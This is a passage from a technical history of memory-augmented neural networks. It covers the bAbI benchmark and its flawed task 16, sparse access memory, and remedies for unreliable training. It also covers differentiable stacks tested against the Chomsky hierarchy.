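| Network | Training | Mean error | Failed tasks | Error on task 16 | Mean error without task 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End Memory Network | joint | 7.5% | 6 | 0.2% | 7.9% |
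| End-to-End Memory Network | separate | 4.2% | 3 | 51.8% | 1.7% |
| Differentiable neural computer | joint | 3.8% | 2 | 55.1% | 1.1% |
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | joint | 2.9% | 1 | 54.1% | 0.2% |
| EntNet | joint | 7.4% | 4 | 52.1% | 5.0% |
| EntNet | separate | 0.5% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

EntNet was the first network to pass all 20 tasks, but only when a separate model was trained for each task. The bAbI team had asked for a single model across all the tasks, and a single EntNet trained on all of them did about as well as the End-to-End Memory Network of the year before. EntNet also depended on the larger training set. Henaff and colleagues found that with the original 1,000 questions per task, it failed 15 tasks with a mean error of 29.6%, while the End-to-End Memory Network failed 11 with a mean error of 13.9%.

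Task 16 accounts for almost all of the sparse machine's 2.9% error. Without that task, the sparse machine would beat even the separately trained EntNets.

### Counting colours

Task 16 tests induction. If Bernhard is a frog, Bernhard is yellow and Lily is a frog, then Lily is probably yellow too. Many networks got stuck at about 50% error. Franke and colleagues traced this largely to faults in the data, although it had looked like a limit on the networks' ability to reason.

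The stories use only four colours, and the right one often appears several times. Among 9,000 training questions, a network that names the most frequent colour is right in 3,449 cases and has an even chance in another 1,370. In the remaining 4,181, the right colour appears only once. Franke and colleagues assumed a one-in-four guess for these, which brings the total to about 58%. That is probably too generous, since the counting rule gives the wrong answer whenever another colour appears more often. If it were wrong in all 4,181 cases, accuracy would be 46% and error 54%, very close to what the stuck networks scored.

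Counting is easy to learn and quickly reduces the error. To do better, a network has to replace it with a three-step chain from name to animal to another animal's colour, and the first small steps in that direction may not reduce the error any further, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to follow. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already found that it could help to remove the softmax from the memory reads for the first part of training and put it back later. With 1,000 training questions, this cut the error on task 16 from over 50% to 1.6%. It didn't always work, and a version that used the same sentence vectors on every pass stayed at around 50%.

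Franke and colleagues solved this by changing the data. They trained an improved differentiable neural computer first on stories in which the colours and animals were all different, and then on the original ones. Its best run's error on task 16 fell from 49.9% to zero, and its mean error over all tasks fell from 2.8% to 0.3%, with no failures. The architecture had been able to do the task all along. So the ranking of the leading designs had largely depended on one badly balanced task, which mostly measured whether a model got stuck during training.

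### What bAbI success was worth on real text

Miller and colleagues tested how much accuracy a system loses when it answers questions from text instead of a database. They collected about 100,000 questions on films that could be answered from either a database or Wikipedia. Their key-value network answered 93.9% correctly from the database and 76.2% from Wikipedia. To find the source of the difference, they turned the database into artificial articles. With one fixed sentence pattern for each kind of fact, accuracy fell to 82.9%. When they used many patterns, joined facts with conjunctions and replaced film titles with "it", accuracy fell to 72.5%. Just over half of the loss between the database and these last articles therefore came from putting the facts into simple sentences.

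"Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents" also reports results on WikiQA, where a system has to find the sentence in a Wikipedia article that answers a question. The plain memory network scored 0.517 in mean average precision, hardly better than the 0.510 for weighted word counting. The key-value version scored 0.707 and narrowly beat the best rival at 0.706. Storing the text in a more suitable form improved the score far more than adding a memory did.

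Results were similar on the Children's Book Test, which Hill and colleagues introduced in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015). In this test, a system reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next. When the missing word was a name, EntNet scored 48% in its general form and 62% in a simplified form, from which Henaff and colleagues had removed most of the learned updating and the step that lets old information fade. Readers built around attention scored 69% to 72%. The best system in their comparison, at 73%, was also a memory-augmented network, so the use of memory does not by itself explain EntNet's lower scores.

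Franke and colleagues gave their improved differentiable neural computer a larger test, with 380,298 training questions about CNN news articles. Each question was a summary sentence with one name removed. The dataset replaced all names with arbitrary tokens, so a system couldn't rely on knowing who the people were. One version of the machine answered 69.0% correctly, and another, which also read the text backwards, answered 69.8%. An LSTM reader had managed 57.0%, but four specialised readers scored between 72.4% and 77.9%. Franke and colleagues hadn't tuned the machine for the task, so more work might have closed some of the gap. Still, its best bAbI runs, with about 3% error, gave little indication of how it would rank on news.

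Translation was perhaps the fairest test, since the network could use its memory in any way. On Romanian to English, ordinary translation networks with added memory parts lost 0.3 to 0.9 BLEU points, while a Neural Turing Machine or differentiable neural computer translating on its own lost 1.5 to 1.9. Collier and Beel found that the memory machines had learned almost the same procedure as an ordinary network with attention. The Neural Turing Machine wrote each source word into the next slot, then looked the words up by content as it translated. It also wrote to slots it had just read, possibly to mark those words as done. If a machine with erasing and several kinds of addressing mostly learns to store everything in order and look it up, one might as well build that procedure in.

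### From bAbI to SQuAD and GLUE

By then the popular tests had changed. In 2016 researchers at Stanford released SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions whose answers are stretches of text in Wikipedia paragraphs. Many networks built for bAbI-style tasks could not attempt this because they could produce only one word. *Long-Term Memory Networks for Question Answering* (Ma, Chitta and colleagues, 2017) called this limit "a major drawback" and added an LSTM that could write longer answers. It reported state-of-the-art performance on SQuAD and on two sets based on bAbI. GLUE followed in 2018, with nine tasks, each on a single sentence or a pair of sentences. Neither SQuAD nor GLUE required a system to revise stored information as a situation changed.

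Language modelling, the prediction of the next word, became even more important, because any text can serve as training data. Memory networks did respectably at it. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard set of newspaper text, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network reached 111 and a tuned LSTM reached 115. On text from Wikipedia, the figures were 147 and 154, and raising the network's number of passes from two to seven had cut its perplexity from 187 to 147. Much larger LSTMs did better, as their paper acknowledged, but the trend was encouraging, and *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) described "a surge of interest" in such memories. The network in these experiments held the last 100 or 200 words and did not learn what to erase. The survey *Neural Machine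 Translation* could cite only six papers by the end of 2019 that applied memories operated by the network itself to real-world problems, four of them on translation.

There is a good case that bAbI misled the field. The ranking of its best runs depended largely on a flawed task and on whether models were trained on the tasks jointly or separately. A high score was also weak evidence for the parts that distinguished the differentiable neural computer from a memory network. When Franke and colleagues examined one as it answered bAbI questions, it read only by content. The temporal links had little effect, and the gates that free memory showed no very meaningful pattern. bAbI was also an easier test of reasoning than it looked. Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, tried existing memory designs on an inference task from neuroscience and found that they struggled to connect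 distant facts.

Weston and colleagues had a reasonable defence of bAbI, which they had presented as a set of prerequisites. A system that failed one task would probably fail real tasks that needed the same kind of reasoning, but a system that passed them all might still be far from understanding language. They wrote that the tasks were "not a substitute for real data" and that any method which did well should then be tried on real text. On this view, 0.5% error showed only that a design was ready for that next test, and researchers who treated the score as an end in itself were misusing the benchmark.

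The prerequisite claim has its own weakness. LSTMs failed 16 of the 20 tasks even with 10,000 training questions per task, yet they were the standard choice for translation at the time. If translation doesn't need the kind of reasoning bAbI tests, the tasks were prerequisites for less than the paper's title suggested. The team also worried that large amounts of real data push researchers towards simple models and keep them there. That was a fair concern in 2015, but in the following years simple models with a great deal of data achieved much more than the team expected.

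The results on real text also exposed a weakness. As the film experiment shows, much of the difficulty lay in extracting facts from sentences, and a better memory helps little with that. Tests that exclude background knowledge couldn't measure how much a system would gain from learning it. But a news article or a sentence to be translated doesn't change while the network reads it, so the tests on real text gave a writable memory little chance to help. Although they justified dropping it for the language tasks of the day, they are much weaker evidence about problems like the grid world, where the facts keep changing and the network that could update its memory won easily.

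## Attempts to make the memory cheaper and training steadier

Within about two and a half years of the *Nature* paper, researchers had fixed the two best-known faults of differentiable computers, their heavy computing requirements and their unreliable training. These fixes provide a rough natural experiment for testing whether poor hardware fit and difficult training caused the decline. The test is imperfect because a design with two serious faults may stay unused when someone fixes only one.

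### What a dense memory costs

Soft addressing accesses every memory slot, so a million slots require about a thousand times as much computation per step as a thousand slots, even if the network needs only one of them.

Training also takes a lot of storage, because backpropagation through time uses the memory's contents as they were at each step. The slope for a slot's score, w_i × (m_i − r), includes the slot's content m_i when the machine read it, and later writes may have changed that content. The simplest solution is to keep a copy of the whole memory for every step. At four bytes per number, a memory of 64,000 slots with 32 numbers each takes about 8 megabytes, so a hundred steps take about 800 megabytes.

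The real figure was far higher. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* reports that a Neural Turing Machine with 64,000 slots used 29 GiB over 100 steps, more than most graphics cards of 2016 could hold. The difference is presumably because a straightforward implementation also stores the intermediate results of every comparison, erasure and addition.

### Sparse Access Memory

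The same paper introduced Sparse Access Memory, which reads only the slots that best match the key, typically four or eight. It averages those and gives all the others a weight of exactly zero.

Writing is similarly limited. The controller can add to the slots it has just read, or wipe and reuse the slot that has gone longest without use. Its write weighting is:

w_write = α·(γ·w_read + (1 − γ)·u)

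Here w_read is the read weighting from the previous step, u is 1 for the longest-unused slot and 0 for the rest, and α and γ are gates that the controller sets. If a head reads four slots, its next write changes at most five.

The machine keeps an index of the memory so that it can find the best matches without checking every slot. For short slots, the index is a set of search trees, which divide the stored vectors into ever smaller groups by comparing one coordinate at a time. A balanced tree over a million slots is about 20 comparisons deep. For long slots, the index uses hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. Both methods are approximate, and no gradient passes through them. The error signal reaches only the slots that the search returns.

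Sparse writing also removes the need to store a copy of the memory at every step. The machine keeps one memory and a list of changes. During the backward pass it undoes the changes in reverse order, which restores the memory as it was at each earlier step.

With a million memory slots, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds for the Neural Turing Machine and 7 milliseconds for Sparse Access Memory. With 64,000 slots and 100 steps, the Neural Turing Machine needed 29 GiB of storage, while Sparse Access Memory needed 7.8 MiB plus 53 MiB to set up the memory. In total, Sparse Access Memory used about 490 times less storage.

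Sparse addressing did not hurt learning, even though the point of soft addressing was to give every slot a gradient. Over 30 seeds, the sparse machine learned to copy about as fast as the dense ones, and it learned associative recall and sorting faster. This is probably because a slot with a tiny weighting received almost no gradient in the dense machine either, so little is lost by ignoring it.

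Rae, Hunt and colleagues trained the machine with two million slots. On associative recall it reached sequences of more than 4,000 steps, and a network trained on lengths of up to 10,000 still did much better than chance at 200,000. It also made fewer errors than the dense machines at learning to label handwritten characters it had never seen. With 2,048 slots, a sparse version of the differentiable neural computer that kept only about eight links per slot ran about 440 times faster than the original. In the same month that Graves and his colleagues published their *Nature* paper, DeepMind had a memory of the size they thought real-world data would need.

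### Search trees and graphics chips

The team behind the sparse-memory paper ran all its speed and storage tests on a desktop computer with an Intel Xeon processor, according to the paper's supplement. By then researchers mostly trained large neural networks on graphics chips, so the savings may not carry over to that hardware.

Search trees can run on graphics chips but are poorly suited to them. A graphics chip is fast when thousands of its units perform the same operation on neighbouring data. In a tree search, each comparison determines the next one, and different queries soon need different parts of memory. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017) reports that earlier search methods for graphics chips used algorithms with too little parallelism or made poor use of the chip's memory. *GTS* (2024) is one of many attempts to make search trees run efficiently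 on these chips.

The trees accounted for only part of the speedup. When Sparse Access Memory scanned all million slots for the best matches, it was still more than 100 times faster than the Neural Turing Machine. Scoring every slot against a key is a matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do well. Picking out the few best scores was harder, and Johnson and colleagues identified this step as a bottleneck. Their method made nearest-neighbour search 8.5 times faster than the previous best on graphics chips, and they released the code in early 2017. They tested it on fixed collections of images, whereas Sparse Access Memory changes its contents at every step, so adapting the method would have taken work. But the obstacle looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental one.

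*HiMA* (Tao and Zhang, 2021) measured where the original differentiable neural computer spends its time, using a trained network with 1,024 memory slots on bAbI questions. A GPU took 5.16 milliseconds per test and a CPU took 10.94, so the GPU was only about twice as fast. The memory accounted for more than 95% of the time on both.

Reading and writing the slots took 53% of the time on the ordinary processor but only 4% on the graphics chip, which did it 28 times faster. Choosing where to write, which included sorting the slots by usage, took 72% of the graphics chip's time, or about 3.7 milliseconds, compared with little more than one millisecond on the ordinary processor. At this size, then, sorting the slots slowed the graphics chip more than accessing every one of them did. The sparse version had replaced the sort with a simple list of least recently used slots, so it might have helped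 on a graphics chip too, though for a different reason from the one its designers emphasised.

Tao and Zhang also designed a special chip for the machine. In simulation, the chip was up to 437 times faster than the graphics chip. Poor hardware fit was therefore a real problem that a special chip could partly fix, but few people would build one for a network that hardly anyone used.

Jack Rae and Timothy Lillicrap, who helped design Sparse Access Memory, later chose a different approach. In *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019) objected that sparse attention often needs custom code to run efficiently and still has to store everything. They instead compressed old memories using ordinary dense operations, and trained their largest model on 256 cores of Google's own AI chips. One compression method they tried kept the most-used memories,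 an idea they took from the differentiable neural computer. It did slightly worse than a learned convolution, a standard operation that those chips run well.

### The average run

Differentiable computers looked competitive in their best bAbI runs, but their average results were much worse, as the table shows. The figures are error rates for single networks trained on all 20 tasks, and the number after ± shows how much the runs varied.

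| Network | Trained by | Runs | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable neural computer | Graves and colleagues | 20 | 3.8% | 16.7 ± 7.6% |
| Differentiable neural computer | Rae, Hunt and colleagues | 15 | 5.2% | 12.8 ± 4.7% |
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | Rae, Hunt and colleagues | 15 | 2.9% | 6.4 ± 2.5% |
| Sparse Access Memory | Rae, Hunt and colleagues | 15 | 4.1% | 11.5 ± 5.9% |
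| Dense counterpart of Sparse Access Memory | Rae, Hunt and colleagues | 15 | 3.3% | 8.7 ± 6.4% |
| Steadier version | Franke and colleagues | 5 | 3.6% | 6.3 ± 2.7% |
| Steadier version, reading in both directions | Franke and colleagues | 5 | 2.8% | 3.2 ± 0.5% |

The best run of the original machine failed two tasks, while an average run failed about eleven. Training 20 networks and keeping the one that does best on held-out questions is legitimate, but it takes 20 times as much computation. Franke and colleagues needed between two and nine days of training per experiment on one graphics card. Even at two days each, 20 runs would occupy the card for 40 days, and comparing several settings would require repeating all 20 runs for each setting.

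Papers also tend to cite best-run figures without labelling them as such. *PonderNet* (2021) lists the differentiable neural computer at 3.8 ± 0.6 in a column headed "Average Error", although 3.8 is the score of the best original run. This makes the model look far more reliable than it was.

The sparse version of the differentiable neural computer halved the original's average error, but it isn't clear that sparsity was the reason. Sparse Access Memory did somewhat worse than its dense counterpart, though the difference could be chance. The sparse differentiable neural computer was also simpler in other ways. It had no usage sort, and for convenience its designers didn't pass gradients through the links. Having fewer delicate parts to train may have helped as much as reading fewer slots.

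### Networks that ignore their memory

Franke and colleagues investigated why some training runs failed. They trained several copies of the differentiable neural computer that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that some solved a bAbI task while others memorised the training stories. They then checked how much of each answer came from the memory, and found that it strongly influenced the answers in the successful networks but had almost no influence in the failed ones.

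The design makes this failure easy. The machine's output is

y = W_h·h + W_μ·μ + b

where h is the controller's own output, μ is what it has read from memory, and W_h, W_μ and b are learned weights. The term W_h·h is a bypass, which lets the controller answer without using the memory at all. Early in training the memory returns little but noise, so gradient descent can reduce the error faster by relying on the controller. This can become self-reinforcing. The error signal reaches the memory's contents through W_μ, so if training shrinks W_μ, the memory gets less signal from which to learn anything useful.

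One remedy was dropout on the bypass, which randomly switches off some of the controller's direct connections to the output during training (10% in these experiments) so that the machine can't depend on them fully. The other was layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard mean and spread to keep them from becoming very large or very small.

Franke and colleagues tested these remedies on a version without the temporal links, which averaged 17.6% error on bAbI. Normalisation alone reduced the error to 13.6%, bypass dropout alone to 9.7%, and the two together to 6.3%. Memory use had at first only been correlated with success, but the gain from weakening the bypass is good evidence that the bypass caused some of the errors.

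The best run hardly changed, at 3.6% compared with 3.8% for the original. The remedies mostly made good runs more common, as one would expect if the architecture was adequate but training often failed to find the solution.

Reading in both directions brought the average error down to 3.2%, with very little variation between seeds. This is less purely a repair, because reading backwards also gives the network information about the question before it writes to memory.

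Csordás and Schmidhuber tackled the same problem by fixing faults they had found in the addressing. Their runs of the original design averaged 16.9% error, close to the published average. With masked keys and proper wiping of freed slots, the average fell to 9.5 ± 1.6%. They also gave the network three blank steps before each answer for extra computation. Their changes needed few extra weights and hardly slowed the network.

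### Seven public versions

The older Neural Turing Machine had a more basic problem. Its designers published no code, and their paper left several choices open, including what the memory should contain before the first write. In 2018 Collier and Beel found seven public implementations. Three had reports of gradients becoming NaN ("not a number"), which ends a training run. Others learned slowly or came with no figures on learning speed.

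Five of the seven filled the memory with random numbers at the start. Collier and Beel compared this with a learned starting memory and with one that held 0.000001 everywhere, training ten networks for each. The constant worked best on all three tasks they tried. On copying, it was about 3.5 times faster than the learned start, while networks with a random start failed to solve the task in the time allowed. On associative recall, the constant was 5.3 times faster than the random start. These figures are for the median run, so a few runs could have failed without showing up in them, but the differences are large.

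The paper doesn't explain why starting the memory at a constant value works so well. Probably a nearly empty slot adds almost nothing to a soft read, whereas random contents add noise to every read until the network has learned which slots to use. Much of the neural Turing machine's bad reputation outside DeepMind seems to have come from this one unstated setting. Once this was corrected, the machine learned at close to the published speed and took at most about 1.2 times as long as the differentiable neural computer.

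The repair allowed a fairly direct test of the idea that differentiable computers faded because they were hard to train. When Collier and Beel added such a memory to a translation network in 2019, they reported no problems in training it. An earlier team had to train a similar network without the memory first and attach it afterwards. Yet the new network translated no better overall than ordinary attention, so easier training was not enough to justify using the memory on that task.

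### Why the repairs came to little

Timing explains part of this. The steadier versions appeared in July 2018 and April 2019, when the LSTM was no longer the main competitor. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), also from July 2018, introduced a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and can stop after a different number of repetitions for each word. Its best run averaged 0.29% error on bAbI and failed no tasks, not even task 16. The comparison isn't entirely even, because this network received each sentence as a single vector while the differentiable neural computer read word by word. Still, a researcher choosing a design that summer had little reason to prefer one with 6.3% error, or even 3.2%.

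The ordinary Transformer did badly on the same test. Dehghani and colleagues got 22.1% error from its best run, with 12 failed tasks, worse than the average run of the original differentiable neural computer. They tried several sizes and settings, and it always memorised the training data. They also found that it generalised poorly to strings longer than those in training, a problem external memories were meant to fix. The Transformer became dominant because of its results on translation and language modelling, where it was also much quicker to train, rather than by beating differentiable computers on the tasks they were designed for.

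The sparse memory made large memories practical, but few people adopted it. Late arrival doesn't explain this, since it came out about eight months before the Transformer, while the LSTM was still the usual choice. However, each step still had to wait for the one before, while a Transformer handles all the positions at once during training. Rae, Hunt and colleagues argued that no memory searched by content could beat theirs in how time and storage grow with the number of slots. They may well be right, but the Transformer succeeded despite comparing every position with every other, because it does so in large parallel multiplications.

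The designs' poor reputation also persisted after these fixes. *Hebbian Memory-Augmented Recurrent Networks* (2025) still describes them as computationally demanding and difficult to train, and Tang and Xie wrote in 2026 that the designs' complexity often leads to "fragile behavior in long sequences". Both judgements are fair descriptions of the original versions.

Researchers were also slow to combine the main repairs in one machine. The version from Franke and colleagues came closest, since removing the temporal links also cut training on the news articles from 12 days to 4, but it still read every memory slot. Csordás and Schmidhuber left combining their repairs with the sparse memory to future work. Three years later, *Differentiable Neural Computers with Memory Demon* (2022) built on their repairs and reported an average error of 10.0% on the smaller bAbI training set, against 8.5% for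 the Universal Transformer. The model's designers were still exploring whether they could make it sparse.

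## Differentiable stacks

A memory with fewer ways to read and write should be easier to learn to use. A stack is a pile of items in which only the top one can be reached. Pushing adds an item to the top and popping removes the top item, so the last item in is always the first one out, and the controller never has to learn where to look. For slots of 20 numbers, a stack needs only 22 control numbers at each step (the 20 to store, one for how strongly to push and one for how strongly to pop), compared with 66 for a write head of the Neural Turing Machine.

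### Brackets and the Chomsky hierarchy

Stacks suit nested structures such as brackets. To check the string ( { } ), a program pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. At each closing bracket, it pops the top item and checks that the two match. A counter would be enough for one kind of bracket, but with two kinds the program has to remember the order of the open brackets, and 20 open brackets can come in 2^20 orders, more than a million. A machine with a fixed number of states therefore fails beyond some depth, while a stack can grow as the nesting gets deeper.

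Sentences nest too. In "The keys that the man who runs the shop lost are here", the verb "are" belongs to "keys", and the clause between them has another clause inside it.

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts such patterns by the memory a machine needs to handle them. Regular patterns need only a fixed number of states, and context-free patterns, such as matched brackets, also need a stack. Context-sensitive patterns, such as a string followed by an exact copy of itself, need a tape on which the machine can reach every cell. A stack alone can't produce the copy, because it returns items in reverse order. Patterns at the top of the hierarchy need a Turing machine with an unlimited tape.

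### Pushing and popping by fractions

A pushdown automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a stack. Das, Giles and Sun built a neural version in 1992. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun and Giles, 2017), a paper from the 1990s that went online much later, describes a stack that accepts fractional pushes and pops, so that gradient descent can train the network that operates it. After training, Sun and Giles rounded the whole machine to an ordinary pushdown automaton. On three simple languages, including balanced parentheses, the extracted automaton was correct for strings of any length. The rounding matters because small errors in a fractional stack can build up over a long string.

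The idea returned in 2015. Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, designed a stack that keeps every vector the controller has ever pushed and gives each one a strength. The vectors V(i) never change, and only their strengths s(i) do. At each step the controller outputs a pop signal u, a push signal d and a new vector. The pop comes first and removes u units of strength, starting from the top:

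s_new(i) = max(0, s(i) − max(0, u − Σ_{j>i} s(j)))

The sum covers everything above item i. The new vector then goes on top with strength d, and the stack returns the topmost unit of strength:

r = Σ_i min(s(i), max(0, 1 − Σ_{j>i} s(j)))·V(i)

Suppose the controller pushes A at strength 0.8. At the next step it pops 0.3, which leaves A at 0.5, and pushes B at 0.6. The read takes all 0.6 of B and fills the rest of the unit with 0.4 of A, so it returns 0.6·B + 0.4·A. The remaining 0.1 of A stays hidden. A pop of 0.9 at the following step would remove B completely and lower A to 0.2. The read changes gradually with the pop strength u and the push strength d, so it has a gradient with respect to both, except where the stack is already empty or the change affects only hidden items.

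Grefenstette and his colleagues also built a queue, which pops and reads from the opposite end, and a deque, or double-ended queue, which allows both.

Three months earlier, Joulin and Mikolov had published a simpler design in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (2015). Their controller assigns probabilities to pushing, popping and doing nothing. The machine computes the stack that each action would produce, then averages the three slot by slot, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the stack holds 10 on top of 4, and the controller pushes 7 with probability 0.6, does nothing with 0.3 and pops with 0.1. The new top is 0.6×7 + 0.3×10 + 0.1×4 = 7.6, and the slot below becomes 0.6×10 + 0.3×4 = 7.2. After this one step, neither 10 nor 4 remains in the stack. Grefenstette and colleagues objected that this mixing compresses the stored information and so loses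 the unlimited capacity of a real stack. That is true when the controller splits its probability among several actions, but the mixing almost disappears once it has learned to put nearly all the probability on one.

### Reversing strings and moving verbs

Grefenstette and colleagues trained their designs on five tasks with strings of 8 to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of 65 to 128. The table shows how often each network got a whole test string right. An LSTM controlled each of the memories.

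| Task | Best plain LSTM | With stack | With queue | With deque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Swap each pair of neighbours | 2% | 0% | 55% | 53% |
| Move verbs to the end | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add grammatical gender | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

On strings of the training length, the plain LSTM copied with 98% accuracy and reversed with 95%. The LSTM in the reversal test had eight layers and seven to nine times as many weights as the stack network, so it didn't fail for lack of size. The match between memory and task mattered most, since the stack network could reverse strings but not copy them, while the queue network could only copy.

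The last two tasks imitate translation from English to German. On these tasks, the plain LSTM did nearly as well as the others, even on long strings. Grefenstette and colleagues attributed this to the short-range patterns that dominate both tasks. So already in 2015, a stack helped less on tasks that were more like language.

Training was unreliable at first, and the team had to restart it with new seeds until a run worked. They traced the problem to controllers that began by popping more than they pushed. Each item then disappeared one step after it arrived, so the network couldn't learn whether keeping it would help. They fixed this by setting the starting bias of the pop signal to −1, which lowers the signal from about 0.5 to about 0.27. The network then learned the right procedure on short copying tasks with every seed they tried. Much of the apparent difficulty came from one initial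 value, as it did with the starting contents of the Neural Turing Machine's memory.

### What trained networks did with the stack

A network with a stack doesn't necessarily learn to use it as one. *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* (Hao et al., 2018) examined the pushes and pops of Grefenstette-style networks trained on tasks such as reversing strings and predicting context-free languages. Some networks learned the expected strategy, but more complex ones often used the stack as unstructured memory and reached only approximate solutions. Stack networks were also harder to train than LSTMs. *The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (Mali, Ororbia and Giles, 2019) likewise found that many recurrent networks, with or without a memory, failed to converge on context-free grammars without prior knowledge.

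These findings complicate this period's best result for stacks on ordinary text. *Memory Architectures in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Yogatama, Miao and colleagues, 2018) compared a stack with sequential and random-access memories on Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. The stack consistently gave the lowest perplexity, and letting the network pop several items at once lowered it further. Yogatama and colleagues took this as support for the theory that natural language has a context-free backbone. The theory may be right, but a stack can lower a network's perplexity even if the network doesn't use it to follow grammar.

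### Fifteen tasks, 20,910 networks

The strongest evidence that the built-in structure had a real effect came from DeepMind in 2022. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from three levels of the hierarchy. The main comparison had five designs: a simple recurrent network, the same network with a Joulin and Mikolov stack, the same network with a tape, an LSTM and a small Transformer. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500.

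The table shows the percentage of output symbols each design got right on the longer strings in eight of the tasks. Guessing would give about 20% or 50%, depending on the task. Each figure comes from the best of ten seeds, because the researchers wanted to know whether a design could learn the procedure at all. They counted 90% as a success.

| Task | Level | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
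|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even count | regular | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | context-free | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | context-free | 41 | 59 | 33 | 96 | 95 |
| Solve an equation | context-free | 51 | 68 | 26 | 56 | 64 |
| Write a string twice | context-sensitive | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | context-sensitive | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
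| Multiply binary numbers | context-sensitive | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | context-sensitive | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

Eleven of the 15 tasks were above the regular level. The tape network solved seven of them, the stack network three and the simple recurrent network none. The LSTM and the Transformer solved only sorting, which requires just a count of each symbol. More training data and larger models did not remove these limits.

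The stack network also solved its tasks in the expected way. On arithmetic, it pushed the running result when a bracket opened, left the stack unchanged while it read numbers and operators, and popped the saved result when the bracket closed. On the odd-or-even task, which doesn't need a stack, it never pushed anything. When the training strings were no longer than about ten symbols, the network memorised them and failed to reverse longer ones.

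The tape result is less clean than the stack result because the tape network could jump by exactly the length of the input, which is very helpful for writing a string twice, and had extra computation steps. The stack had only the three general actions. A Transformer that fed each output symbol back in as input was an exception to the pattern, since it wrote strings twice perfectly with no added memory.

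The stack network's best run scored 96% on arithmetic, but its average was only 76%. It averaged 96% on reversal. The tape network averaged 61% on arithmetic. When Delétang and colleagues gave the stack to an LSTM, a more powerful controller, the best arithmetic score fell to 61%, perhaps because the LSTM tended to count with its own internal state instead of the stack.

Speed was not much of a problem at this size. Training on reversal took about 0.9 hours with a stack, 0.5 without one and 1.6 for the Transformer. But the networks were tiny and the training strings short, so working one step at a time added little training time.

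### Following every parse at once

An ordinary stack has to commit to one interpretation of its input. Suppose a string consists of some symbols followed by the same symbols in reverse, with no marker in the middle. A machine that reads from left to right can't tell when to stop pushing and start popping. Sentences pose a similar problem. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (DuSell, 2023) gives the example "Mary saw a man in the park with a telescope", which has at least three possible structures.

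DuSell and Chiang's solution, first published in 2020, is a stack that follows every possible sequence of actions at once. Each sequence π has a weight ψ(π), the product of the weights of its individual actions, and leaves some vector v(π) on top. In simplified form, the stack returns the weighted average:

r = Σ_π ψ(π)·v(π) / Σ_π ψ(π)

With three actions, a string of 40 symbols has up to 3^40 action sequences, about 12 billion billion. The machine reuses partial sums instead of listing them, but the work still grows with the cube of the string's length. The Joulin and Mikolov stack is the special case in which the choice of action can't depend on what is in the stack.

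In *Stack Attention*, DuSell and Chiang (2023) then replaced ordinary attention in the third of a Transformer's five layers with each kind of stack in turn. On single sentences from Penn Treebank, perplexity was 92.8 for the plain Transformer, 98.7 with the simpler stack and 88.5 with the nondeterministic stack, an improvement of about 5% over the plain Transformer. Each figure comes from the best of 20 runs with about 10 million weights. On a small German-to-English translation task, the nondeterministic stack scored below the plain Transformer at all three model sizes, and the simpler stack beat the plain Transformer at only one.

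Changing one layer of the Transformer to use a stack slowed training from 859 sentences per second to 345 with the simpler stack and 27 with the nondeterministic one, which is 32 times slower. With ordinary attention, the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the length. In DuSell and Chiang's code, it grew in proportion to the length for the simpler stack and to the square of the length for the nondeterministic one. Known parallel parsing methods could in theory reduce this a lot, because earlier layers supply the actions for every position in advance. A recurrent network can't use these methods because each action depends on the previous step.

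Later work suggests that a nondeterministic stack does push a network towards grammar. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) trained networks with about 200,000 weights to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with moving either the main verb or the first verb to the front. Test sentences such as "my raven that doesn't sleep does change" distinguished the two rules. On these, the Transformer with a nondeterministic stack assigned an average probability of 32% to the whole correct question, where earlier work had typically got 0%. On a task about verb tense, however, it still favoured the wrong rule. Recurrent networks with stacks did poorly even on the ordinary test set, probably because their fixed-size state made it hard to copy the sentence.

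### A larger model with a different kind of stack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *StackTrans*, building models with 360 million to 7 billion weights. In a comparison on about 20 billion tokens of text, adding a stack lowered perplexity by about 4% on one collection of test sets (from 34.4 to 32.9) and about 3% on another (from 25.3 to 24.5). Training took 16% longer with the stack. The comparison held the amount of data constant, so part of the gain might vanish if the plain Transformer trained for the same length of time.

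Zhang and colleagues kept the overhead low with a large compromise. They ran the stack through the network's layers, because a stack that runs along the text would have to process words one at a time. The survey in *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes these two kinds of stack. In Zhang's version, the layers push and pop as they process a token, and the stack starts afresh at the next one. It therefore can't hold an opening bracket until the closing one arrives, so only attention can connect the two. The network also reads the whole stack at once, because reading only the top made training unstable.

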